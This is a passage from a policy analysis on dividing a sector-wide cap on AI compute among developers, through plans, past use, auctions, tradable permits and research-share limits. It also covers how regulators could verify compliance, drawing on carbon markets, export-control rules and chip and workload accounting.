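The simplest way to divide a sector cap is to scale all the plans down until they fit:

**allocation = sector cap × the developer's plan ÷ sum of all plans**

In the opening example, five developers each plan to have 2.8 million H100e and the cap is 12 million, so each gets 2.4 million. If developer A claims to need 3.5 million, the plans add up to 14.7 million and A gets 2.86 million, slightly more than it originally planned to have. The four honest developers get 2.29 million each.

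The developers will presumably learn from this. If all five claim 3.5 million H100e, each gets 2.4 million again, with no gain. But the submitted plans now total 17.5 million H100e when developers really want 14 million, so the regulator has made its own bottom-up forecast unreliable.

A limit on each developer reduces the reward for exaggerating. If the regulator accepts no plan above 3 million H100e, developer A can gain only 0.14 million H100e by exaggerating. The regulator could also charge developers for compute they request but don't use, much as Texas now makes data centre applicants pay for grid upgrades.

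### Dividing by past use

A regulator can divide the cap according to each developer's past compute use, which is harder to fake than a plan. Carbon markets call this method grandfathering. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) gives the usual formula, in which each company receives its use in a base period multiplied by a factor below 1 that shrinks over time.

If the base period is still to come, however, developers have a reason to add chips quickly. Suppose that each of the five is on course to have 2 million H100e on the base date, and the regulator will divide the 12 million cap in proportion to what each has. If A adds another 0.5 million by then, it has 2.5 of the sector's 10.5 million and receives 2.86 million, the same as it got by inflating its plan, though this time the extra chips are real. If all five do this, they again receive 2.4 million each, but the sector has 12.5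 million H100e and is already over the cap when it takes effect.

The rush is cheap if the regulator measures use on a single day. Renting 0.5 million H100e for a month at $2 per H100e-hour costs about $720 million, and A would keep the larger allocation for as long as the cap lasted. If the regulator averages use over a full year, A would have to rent the same amount for the whole year to get the same allocation, which would cost almost $8.8 billion.

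A base date in the past prevents the rush, but developers' shares change so fast that the choice of date matters greatly. The table divides 12 million H100e among the five frontier developers using Epoch AI's middle estimates for two dates.

| Developer | Allocation from end-2024 use (million H100e) | Allocation from end-2025 use (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.15 | 3.40 |
| Google DeepMind | 3.44 | 3.08 |
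| Anthropic | 1.71 | 2.32 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 2.03 | 1.95 |
| xAI | 1.66 | 1.25 |

Anthropic would get about a third more under the later date, and xAI would get a quarter less. Neither date reflects the transfer of Colossus 1 in 2026, and a company that started in 2026 would get nothing under either.

### Auctions and tradable permits

In an auction, the regulator offers permits for 12 million H100e and raises the price until developers ask for only that many. A developer that needs 2.8 million and bids for 3.5 million has to pay for permits it can't use, so it has much less reason to exaggerate. If permits sell for almost nothing, the cap is probably too loose to restrict anyone.

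But rich developers can outbid everyone else, and might even buy permits to keep rivals from getting them. The regulator could apply the developer limit to permits as well as chips, so no company could hold more than 3 million.

Developers can also trade permits after the regulator sells them or gives them away. If B has permits for 2.4 million H100e but earns less from its chips than A does, it can sell A permits for 0.4 million. The total stays at 12 million. Trading would suit a sector in which large sites change hands. Without it, Anthropic might have gone over its limit by renting Colossus 1 while xAI held an allocation it could not use.

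Nobody has tried tradable permits for AI compute, but several people have proposed them. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) proposes capping the total compute for high-stakes training runs and letting developers trade permits for it. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards, and a developer with good safeguards would need fewer permits for the same run. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the system.

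The risk weighting gives developers a financial reason to invest in safety, but it makes the cap on compute less exact. Christoph gives no weights, but if, for example, the regulator issued permits for 10²⁸ FLOP and every developer qualified for a weight of 0.8, developers could do 1.25 × 10²⁸ FLOP of training in total. The regulator would have to forecast the evaluators' verdicts as well as the compute. Christoph also acknowledges that developers might split up their runs to stay below the threshold for high-stakes training.

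Bornstein and Bedi propose permits for a different purpose: to cut emissions and help smaller companies compete. Their system covers only inference (running finished models for customers), because they consider a cap on development harsh and harmful to research. Companies would receive permits for electricity free of charge:

**allowance = FLOP the company uses × benchmark power per FLOP × adjustment factor**

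An efficient company would need less than its allowance and could sell the rest. Bornstein and Bedi prove that a company weighing costs against performance uses less compute under such a system, because each FLOP it saves is worth money. In one version of their model, if the permit for a FLOP costs as much as running it, use falls by 29 percent.

But the proof treats each company's allowance as fixed. Under the formula, a company that uses more compute gets a larger allowance, so saving compute this year could leave it with fewer permits later. The formula also has no sector total, so although it encourages efficiency, it would not by itself keep the sector below 12 million H100e or any other figure.

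The most ambitious version is in *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario that the research group AI Futures Project recommends but doesn't predict. In the scenario, the United States, China and other countries agree to limit their production of robots and computing hardware to fourfold growth a year. According to the review *Plan A by AI 2040*, the American cap reaches 5 billion H100e and 80 million robots in 2032, and a permit for one robot costs about $200,000. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) notes that the permits go to the highest bidder and owners can trade them freely, and likens them to a tax on capital.

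The stock of AI compute grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, so a cap that allows fourfold growth would restrict compute only if production had sped up enormously, as the scenario assumes. According to the review, dividing the cap between countries will probably be the hardest part to negotiate. It gives the example of robots, where China leads. A limit per person would reduce that lead, while the United States would object to a limit based on what each country already has. The United States has far more compute than China, so for compute the two countries would probably take each other's positions.

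### The EU carbon market: adding up national plans

The European Union has divided a cap on this scale before. Its carbon market opened in 2005 and requires power stations and factories to hold an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. In the first phase, from 2005 to 2007, each country set its own total in a national plan and divided it among its sites. ICAP's *EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)* explains that the European cap was the sum of these national totals.

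That sum was 6,542 million tonnes over three years, and actual emissions were 6,093 million, 7 percent less, according to *European Union Emissions Trading Scheme* (2009), a review by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. Only Italy, Spain, Slovenia and the United Kingdom emitted more than their plans allowed. The price of an allowance peaked at €29.75 in April 2006 and later fell almost to zero, because companies had more allowances than they needed and could not save them for the next phase.

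Some of the surplus could have come from real cuts in emissions. Ellerman and Buchner (2008), in *Over-allocation or abatement?*, found that emissions were about 3 percent below allocations in the first two years, when the carbon price was still high, and tried to separate the effect of real cuts from that of over-allocation. But the National Audit Office reports that most experts blamed excessive allocations, and the European Commission says that the first caps were based on estimates because there was no reliable data.

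The governments that allocated EU carbon allowances had the same data problem a compute regulator has now. Buchner, Carraro and Ellerman (2006), in *The Allocation of European Union Allowances*, studied ten countries and found that nearly all had good figures for national emissions but poor ones for individual sites. Where earlier site records existed, they could differ by up to 20 percent from the companies' new figures. Governments had little time and often no legal power to demand data, so they relied on voluntary reports from companies whose free allowances depended on what they reported.

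Missing data also determined the base years. Germany wanted to use 1990 emissions, which would have rewarded companies that had cut early, but nobody could reconstruct those figures. Most countries used the last few years and ignored earlier cuts. A regulator that wants to use a past base date for compute should therefore start collecting records before it needs them.

National forecasts put some limit on what industries could claim, although Buchner and colleagues found the forecasts unreliable and open to gaming. The forecasts could not do the same at the European level as long as the cap was the sum of the countries' own totals. The Commission could reject excessive plans, and for the second phase it cut ten countries' proposals by 67 million tonnes, or 7 percent, according to Energy Risk's *EC takes firm line on emission allowances*. From 2013 the EU replaced the national caps with a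 single European one and made auctions the normal way to distribute allowances.

For compute, this is strong evidence against setting a sector cap by adding up developers' plans. If the regulator in the opening example set the cap at 14 million H100e and the industry could supply only 13 million, the cap would restrict nobody. The regulator should base the total on a separate forecast or a policy goal, then divide it among developers.

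Trading between the levels worked better. British sites emitted 13 percent more than their allocations, but they bought allowances from other countries, so the excess did not break the European cap. A regulator can tolerate errors in how it divides the cap among developers if they can trade permits and the total holds. But getting the total right is difficult even with good data. The second phase used verified emissions, but the 2008 economic crisis reduced emissions more than planned and created another large surplus of allowances.

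### The AI Diffusion Rule: company shares and country totals

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a set of export controls on advanced chips that came close to limiting AI compute at two levels. According to Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the rule combined relative limits for companies with absolute caps for countries.

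The rule sorted countries into tiers. Companies based in tier one, the most trusted countries, could apply for a status that gave them blanket permission to build data centres in most of the world. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a company with this status had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States, and could put no more than a quarter outside tier one and no more than 7 percent in any one tier-two country.

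BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control office, also set a quota for each tier-two country, measured in the total processing performance of its chips. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that other buyers' licences depended on whether the country had used up its quota.

A percentage limit for each company can't guarantee a fixed total for a country. At 7 percent, a company with 3 million H100e could put 210,000 in one tier-two country, and five such companies could put 1.05 million there. If they all grew fourfold, mostly at home, the same percentage would allow 4.2 million. Because these companies had blanket permission, the quota seems to have limited other buyers but not the country's total. A regulator that sets limits at two levels has to state which chips count towards both.

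The company limits were easier to check, because a company could verify its own compliance without knowing what its competitors were building, while a country quota required somebody to keep a running total across buyers. Nobody knows how well either would have worked, because the Commerce Department withdrew the rule before it took effect. The entry *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* in AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists the rule as defunct.

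### Limiting the share spent on research

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested that each American developer use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research with published results. That would leave at most 5 percent for making models more capable.

The publication rule exists because auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research. A company that used the 25 percent to improve its models would have to share the results with its competitors. The group still assumes that some of the safety work would advance capabilities, by as much as using another 5 percent of compute for capabilities research would. It recommends starting the safety minimum at about 5 percent and raising it once the rule works. Developers would also have to agree not to train on customers' data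 or buy AI-generated data from outside, since a friendly customer could otherwise do part of their research for them.

The group's November proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), would limit research directly. From January 2027, developers could spend at most 15 percent of their compute on capabilities research, and independent auditors would check the shares they report. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly speed up their own development, by about a year. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent AI from taking control, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable. They published quickly and say they are not very confident in any one detail.

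In their example, a developer starts with 64 percent of its compute in capabilities research and 19 percent serving customers. With a limit of 15 percent, research would lose more than three-quarters of its compute at once. But the limit applies to a share, and the developer's total keeps growing:

**years until research compute recovers = ln(old share ÷ new share) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)**

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm. If total compute grows fourfold a year, research compute returns to its old level after 1.05 years, or about 13 months. If it grows threefold, recovery takes about 16 months. The table shows this for a developer that has 1 million H100e when the limit begins and used 640,000 of them for research before that.

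| Years after the cut | Research compute, fourfold growth (H100e) | Research compute, threefold growth (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| 1 | 600,000 | 450,000 |
| 2 | 2.4 million | 1.35 million |

To keep research at 150,000 H100e under fourfold annual growth, the regulator would have to lower the limit to 3.75 percent after one year and to about 0.9 percent after two. The delay is also shorter for a developer that already spends less on research. Patel estimates that OpenAI uses half or more of its compute to run models, which leaves at most 50 percent for research. Growth would offset a cut from 50 percent to 15 percent in about 10 months.

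Share limits avoid the aggregation paradox. If every developer uses at most 15 percent of its compute for capabilities research, the sector as a whole also uses at most 15 percent, however many developers there are.

But a developer can raise its research allowance by enlarging its total. Another million H100e for customers would permit 150,000 more for research. In their example, Larsen and Dean calculate the shares from a total that includes idle chips, which make up 7 percent of it. If the law did the same, a developer could keep old chips just to increase its allowance, so the regulator should probably count only chips in use.

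### Objections to caps

Any of these limits could protect the companies that are already large. Free permits based on past use give incumbents a valuable asset. The National Audit Office noted suggestions that some sectors had made windfall profits from free carbon allowances, though robust evidence was hard to get. Share limits can be worse for newcomers, even though they look neutral. Under a 15 percent limit on research, OpenAI could have used about 260,000 H100e for research at the end of 2025, while a start-up with 46,000 in total could have used 6,900. A start-up with no product yet could not meet a requirement to use 70 percent of its compute to serve customers.

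Exempting small companies would solve much of this at first. In the UK, 20 percent of the sites in the carbon market produced 94 percent of the emissions, and Buchner and colleagues report a widespread view that including small sites was not worth the trouble. They also warn that a size threshold gives companies a reason to keep their official size below it.

The policy researcher Séb Krier objects to the plan in *AI 2040* on the grounds that caps let the state create scarcity and decide who profits from it. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that the agreement creates no global central planner, and that published research would reveal the evidence behind decisions to ban particular lines of work. That reply addresses who decides but not who profits. Auctions would help with the second problem because the public gets the money. The EU's carbon permit auctions raised about €43 billion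 in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *What the EU's carbon market review means for climate action*. Christoph would spend part of the proceeds from compute permits on auditors in countries that lack them.

Developers abroad may not be under any cap. Bornstein and Bedi would give permits away because they expect that companies would otherwise move abroad to avoid paying for them. The EU still gives away 43 percent of its carbon allowances for the same reason. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that more controls on compute would give rival countries more reason to build their own chips and computing systems.

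The AI Futures Project replies that the United States can slow down for a while without losing its lead over China. It puts that lead at roughly four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. China might also slow down, and if it didn't, the United States could speed up again. This is a reasonable case for a short slowdown, but it depends heavily on an uncertain estimate. A delay of about a year could use up much of the lead, even though American developers would still make some progress.

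Better algorithms could quickly weaken a fixed cap. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that they reduce the compute needed for a given capability about 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, 12 million H100e could do as much after a year as 42 million could at the start. The regulator would have to cut the cap to 3.4 million to cancel the gain, and few governments would order companies to switch off almost three-quarters of their chips every year.

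A cap might slow this progress, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms. But a cap could also make efficiency more valuable. Bornstein and Bedi argue that American export controls pushed the Chinese developer DeepSeek to get more out of limited hardware. Nobody knows which effect would be larger under a sector cap. Efficiency gains also undermine exemptions for small companies over time, since more developers can reach a given level of capability each year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* points out that the largest developers can use the same gains to stay ahead.

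The AI Futures Project would deal with efficiency by measuring what models can do and adjusting the compute shares accordingly. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, instead proposed that developers agree not to cross common limits, based on perplexity (a way of expressing a model's loss) and other measures, until researchers reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea, but Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should start, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

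Such a limit would not loosen as algorithms improved, provided that the measures tracked capability, and the regulator would have no total to divide among developers. Jared Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models suggests that perplexity alone would not be enough, so the limit would depend heavily on Pachocki's unspecified "other measurements". The regulator would still have to forecast developers' compute to know in advance which of them might reach the limit, and when.

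## Checking reported use against the total

Suppose each developer may have at most 3 million H100e, and the regulator's forecast puts developer A at 3.4 million by June. The regulator can use the forecast to decide which developers to check, but it isn't evidence of a violation. To get evidence, somebody has to count A's chips and, under some rules, find out what they were used for.

The type of cap determines what the regulator has to measure. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a cap on the chips a company owns requires no information about use. The regulator asks every company to declare its chips, then checks that nobody has left out a large cluster. A cap on training, or a limit on the share of compute that goes to research, takes far more work to check, because the same chip can serve customers in the morning and train a model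 in the afternoon.

### Subtracting the uses a developer can explain

For rules about use, researchers have proposed compute accounting, in which the regulator checks whether declared and verified uses explain nearly all of a company's compute. Baker and colleagues describe one version, and Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe another. Both come down to five steps:

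1. Establish which chips the company has. Inspectors can count them and compare serial numbers with sales records.
2. Measure how long the chips were active. Electricity meters on the units that supply each server can do this, with cameras and seals to reveal tampering.
3. Verify the jobs that the company declares. For a training run, the company stores intermediate versions of the model, and the regulator re-runs a few randomly chosen segments to see whether it gets about the same result.
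4. Subtract the idle and verified chip-hours from the total.
5. Work out whether the unexplained remainder is large enough for a violation.

For example, a company with 20,000 H100s has 43.2 million chip-hours available over 90 days. Suppose the meters show 2 million idle hours, and the regulator verifies 30 million hours of training and 10 million of serving customers. That leaves 1.2 million hours unaccounted for, or just under 3 percent. At a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per chip and 40 percent utilisation, those hours could supply 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The company therefore can't have used these chips to train a hidden model above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

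A company could still have trained a model on chips that the regulator doesn't know about. Baker and colleagues expect a violator to choose whichever part of the system is least likely to catch it, so the check is only about as reliable as its weakest part. They also warn that a company could combine a small amount of hidden use on declared chips with a small undeclared cluster. So to rule out a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the regulator might have to rule out half that amount on declared chips and half on undeclared ones.

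### Why hours are easier to count than operations

If a regulator whose limit is in FLOP subtracts the FLOP a company reports from the total its chips performed, an honest company can appear to be hiding computation. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, a company declares a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, but its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. Training reuses results from earlier in the calculation, and to save memory, chips often discard some of these results and calculate them again. The declared figure counts each operation only once, so it leaves out this recomputation.

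Subtracting the declared run from the measured work leaves 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP unexplained, a third of the total, even though the company hid nothing. If the regulator allows every company 50 percent extra to cover recomputation, a company that stores its results instead of recomputing them could do undeclared work half as large as its declared run. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting how much a company may recompute, though a complete ban would make training considerably less efficient. The problem largely disappears when a finished model serves customers, since that normally involves no recomputation.

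The regulator also can't simply read the number of operations off a power meter. Utilisation ranges from below 1 percent to about 90 percent, depending on the job, and its relationship to power use is complicated. Counting chip-hours is easier, but the regulator then has to convert the declared work into hours:

**chip-hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × assumed utilisation)**

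The 90-day run of 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP took 43.2 million chip-hours at 40 percent utilisation. If the regulator assumes 50 percent, it will calculate that the run needed only 34.6 million, and a fifth of the chip-hours the company used will look suspicious. If it assumes 30 percent, it will allow 57.6 million for the run, and the company could use the extra 14.4 million for undeclared work on other chips. Baker and colleagues would set the assumption high and offer companies technical help to reach it.

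### Recognising a job from outside

Baker and colleagues also propose identifying jobs by physical signatures, such as a characteristic pattern of power use. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this by measuring the current that a GPU (the type of chip that includes the H100) drew over 23.4 hours. He fitted a detector only to permitted work (idling and running a finished model), with no examples of forbidden training. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the short stretches of training, including training disguised in five ways. It also detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, after a median of 3 seconds.

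The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate from, but if alarms continued at that pace, 100,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. The regulator would have to look for patterns across many chips instead of investigating every alarm.

More seriously, the detector depends on a clean recording of permitted work. If the operator trains a model during that recording, the detector can later miss hidden training without showing any sign of a fault. Scher and Thiergart had suggested letting an inspector read the code while making the recording. Afterwards, the inspector would need only the sensor until the company changed its software. The experiment also treated all training as forbidden. Under a limit on research, the regulator would have to measure how much training took place and what it was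 for.

A company can also account for chip-hours by showing what its chips could not have done. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of, say, 128 chips with fast connections inside the group and slow ones to the outside. The slow connections can carry text replies to customers but not the data that chips exchange in a large training run. Inspectors could check the network equipment without seeing any code, and recomputation would make no difference. But the limits could interfere with image and video services, and better methods of training across distant sites could make the limits useless.

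### How much a small remainder can hide

A regulator that could explain 99 percent of the world's AI compute, far more than anyone can today, would still leave 1 percent unexplained. With the 16 million H100e that were probably running at the end of 2025, that is 160,000 H100e. At 40 percent utilisation, they could do about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, five times the American threshold. The table repeats the calculation for single companies, using the 6 percent error that Larsen and Dean hope to achieve with their most thorough audits. All rows assume 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for each H100e.

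| Whose compute | H100e | Unexplained | Possible work in 90 days (FLOP) | Remainder small enough to rule out 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world | 16 million | 1% (160,000) | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 0.2% |
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 6% (102,000) | 3.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.9% |
| xAI | 640,000 | 6% (38,400) | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 5% |
| A start-up | 46,000 | 6% (2,760) | 8.6 × 10²⁴ | 70% |

A sector total is almost useless for detecting a single forbidden run, especially because estimates of the compute running at the end of 2025 differ by 4 million H100e. The regulator has to check use company by company, and its checks must be more precise for larger companies.

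These amounts of hidden work are upper limits, because some unexplained time will be short gaps on scattered chips, which a company would struggle to combine into one run. But over a full year, the same remainder could allow four times as much work.

Nuclear plant inspectors have the same problem. They compare the plutonium that should be at a plant with what they can measure, and call the difference "material unaccounted for". The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. At a plant that handles 80 kilograms a year, a 1 percent measurement error is less than a kilogram, but at a plant that handles 8 tonnes a year, it is 80 kilograms, or roughly enough for ten bombs.

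Inspectors can count chips exactly, which they can't do with plutonium. The growing error applies to what the chips did, so it affects rules about use much more than a cap on ownership. But even a perfect balance at declared sites would not reveal secret ones. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, note that the agency's early reliance on routine inspections of facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. The agency has since used a much wider range of information about each country.

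### Matching owners with tenants

Cloud companies have the best records for connecting world chip sales with individual developers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) found that these companies already record what hardware each customer rents, and for how many hours, for billing. Customers can falsify names and addresses but can hardly alter the billed hours. Cloud companies also tend to measure power use and network traffic, though they normally can't inspect a customer's code or data.

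Avellar and Grunewald propose audits of these records. Twice a year, each cloud company would calculate the FLOP it had supplied to every large customer and check the sum against the chip-hours it had billed. If it couldn't measure utilisation, it could assume a standard figure, which would make the FLOP less reliable than the hours. Cloud companies would also have to share information, because a customer can split its work among several of them. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as medium, because a sophisticated company could still evade it.

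A regulator could put the results in a table with a row for every owner and a column for every user. In this invented example, all figures are in millions of H100e.

| Owner | Used by cloud company 1 | Used by cloud company 2 | Used by developer A | Used by developer B | Total owned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Cloud company 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
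| Developer A | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Total used | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

If every company reported all the chips it owns or rents, the four reports would add up to 3.1 million, which counts 1.1 million rented chips twice. In the table, each chip appears once, and the owners' total equals the users' total.

The regulator can also use the table to see whom to question. If B reports renting 0.25 million chips from cloud company 1, the two companies disagree about one specific contract. If both leave the contract out, cloud company 1 can account for only 0.8 million of the 1 million chips that the makers' records show it bought. It could claim to have used the rest itself, which is why Heim and colleagues want the same rules to cover a company's internal use. Covering internal use matters most for Google and Meta, which mostly use their own chips.

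Reporting in chip-hours would also solve the problem of chips that change hands. Colossus 1 provides about 6.6 million H100e-hours a day, which the regulator would have attributed to xAI until the transfer and to Anthropic afterwards.

Sales records usually identify only the first buyer. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest that BIS keep a registry of serial numbers and owners. BIS could pick chips at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to deliver them to a nearby American embassy or trade office. Data centres routinely replace faulty chips, so a few requests should not disrupt them much.

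### The American rule on rented compute

On 16 November 2026, BIS issued a rule that makes some data centre owners identify their customers. According to ChinaTalk, it requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. The rule also covers subsidiaries whose ultimate parent company is Chinese, and BIS will treat a data centre that doesn't answer questions about its customers as a possible violator. Existing providers have 90 days to get a licence or face restrictions on future chips.

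The limit is low, since 760 H100s at 40 percent utilisation would need more than a year to do 10²⁵ FLOP. The rule could also improve estimates of Chinese compute considerably, because ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about a fifth of their compute remotely. It puts the rented amount at about 1.2 million H100e, counting only clusters suitable for training the most advanced models.

The rule gives a regulator with a sector cap only part of the table of owners and users. It doesn't currently cover data centres inside the United States, even when a Chinese company rents them, and it isn't meant to collect figures on what American developers rent at home.

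The rule also exempts compute that a customer uses only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products people see. Checks on a customer's identity can't establish how the customer uses the compute. The company that runs the two largest sites in the Malaysian state of Johor gets 69 percent of its revenue from a customer that ChinaTalk believes to be ByteDance, which develops both recommender systems and large AI models. BIS will have to decide how to verify what the chips are used for, and ChinaTalk doubts whether the Commerce Department will enforce the rule.

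### Publishing how developers use their compute

Even a complete table of owners and users would not let the regulator check a limit on research. Lifland (2026) proposed in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that developers regularly report how they divide their compute between AI research, safety work and customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. He argues that almost any slowdown short of switching off the chips would need such disclosures, because a company could otherwise obey the rules on monitored chips and break them on others.

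A week later, Larsen and Dean published a detailed procedure. A developer would log every job with its chip-hours, chip type, time and owner. For research jobs, the log would also include the code, the data and links to any jobs they started, so an auditor could follow a chain of AI agents that launch work for one another. AI systems and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't, and the developer would estimate how much compute stood idle.

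The developer would publish the result, perhaps every two weeks, with its method, its estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects it had classified as not improving capabilities, chosen in proportion to the compute they used. If a tenth of that compute were in the wrong category, a sample of 30 would include at least one misclassified project 96 percent of the time. If only 2 percent were, the chance would be 45 percent, but a year of fortnightly samples would almost certainly include at least one. The auditor would still have to recognise the mistake from the developer's description.

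Larsen and Dean consider the basic version too weak to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would put developers under strong pressure to cheat. They worry most about compute missing from the log and research put in the wrong category, neither of which requires anyone to lie outright. They estimate that additional measures could keep the error at about 6 percent even under that pressure, but the system is still only a proposal.

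An error of 6 percent would matter a lot under their 15 percent limit on research. If it means 6 percent of all the developer's compute, a developer that reported 15 percent could be using 21 percent, which is 40 percent more than the limit allows. For the developer in their example, whose total compute grows fourfold a year, research compute would then return to its old level after about 10 months instead of 13. The limit would still slow research, but the regulator should plan for the shorter delay.

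### Deciding what to count

Two careful auditors can reach different totals if the regulator hasn't decided what counts. Larsen and Dean put any job that improves capabilities in the restricted category, even if it also makes models safer. This makes it harder to relabel research as safety work, but it could discourage safety work that also makes models more capable, because that work would use up the developer's research allowance. They also count as restricted the generation and filtering of training data, and customer requests that the developer later trains on, which raise the restricted share in their example from 64 to 66 percent.

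A threshold for training runs should count each operation only once, because repeating a calculation doesn't improve the model. A limit on chip-hours should include recomputation, because it also uses chip time.

A similar difficulty arises when one company's model generates data to train another company's model. The compute behind that data contributed to both models, so a regulator could reasonably count it towards the training threshold of each. But a sector total that included both counts would count the same compute twice. The regulator should therefore calculate the sector total separately, not by adding up the totals for each model.

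### Confidentiality and cost

Compute accounting becomes much more intrusive once it covers how compute is used. A list of data centres and chips is moderately sensitive, but re-running a job requires the developer's code, data and model weights, which are its most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues propose re-running jobs on small clusters that both sides trust. The regulator would supply and secure the machines, and the developer would control what information leaves the building, so the regulator might learn only whether the declaration was true.

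Checking the work a developer does for customers could also require storing their requests. Baker and colleagues estimate that storage would add only around 0.01 percent to the cost of running a model, but some customers pay for a promise that the developer will keep nothing. Cryptography may eventually help. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system that lets a company commit to a model and then prove that a particular response came from it. Such proofs could verify the work a company says it did for customers, but they don't show what its other chips were doing.

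The cost depends mainly on how precise the regulator wants to be. One sensor for every chip would mean making and installing millions of devices. One sensor per server rack would be far cheaper but leave a larger unexplained remainder. Security features inside the chips could be more precise than either, but current chips may be too easy to tamper with. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

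### What a regulator could use today

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisory board, lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things inspectors could verify at the time or in the near future. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), December 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concluded that the technical tools still weren't ready. These findings are easier to reconcile when each step of verification is considered separately, because counting chips is much further along than verifying what they do.

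| Step | State in December 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Count chips on site | Feasible with existing methods | Access to sites and a registry of chips |
| Add up rented chip-hours | Cloud companies already keep the records | A duty to report them and an office to match them |
| Measure active hours | Suitable meters and cameras exist | Protection against tampering, on a large scale |
| Recognise training from electrical current | One experiment with 23.4 hours of recordings | Trials in working data centres |
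| Re-run declared jobs | Proposed, with early research | Trusted clusters and better tests for false declarations |
| Audit the share spent on research | Proposed in November 2026 | Agreed definitions, complete logs and auditors with access |

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected that verifying declared jobs by re-running them would take one to five years to develop. If a government banned large training runs before then, it would probably have to shut down data centres or restrict the connections between chips, because it couldn't verify most declared jobs. It could check compliance with a cap on the number of chips much sooner.

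Even a chip count requires inspectors who are hard to fool. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment that accuses three men of conspiring to smuggle servers to China and of showing inspectors replicas that didn't work. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the equipment runs, as well as reading its labels.

Employees can reveal what inspectors miss, and a regulator could set up a whistleblower programme without waiting for new technology. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models, so a large secret project would normally need many people to keep quiet. Baker and colleagues warn that this protection will weaken as AI systems do more of the work and developers need fewer people.
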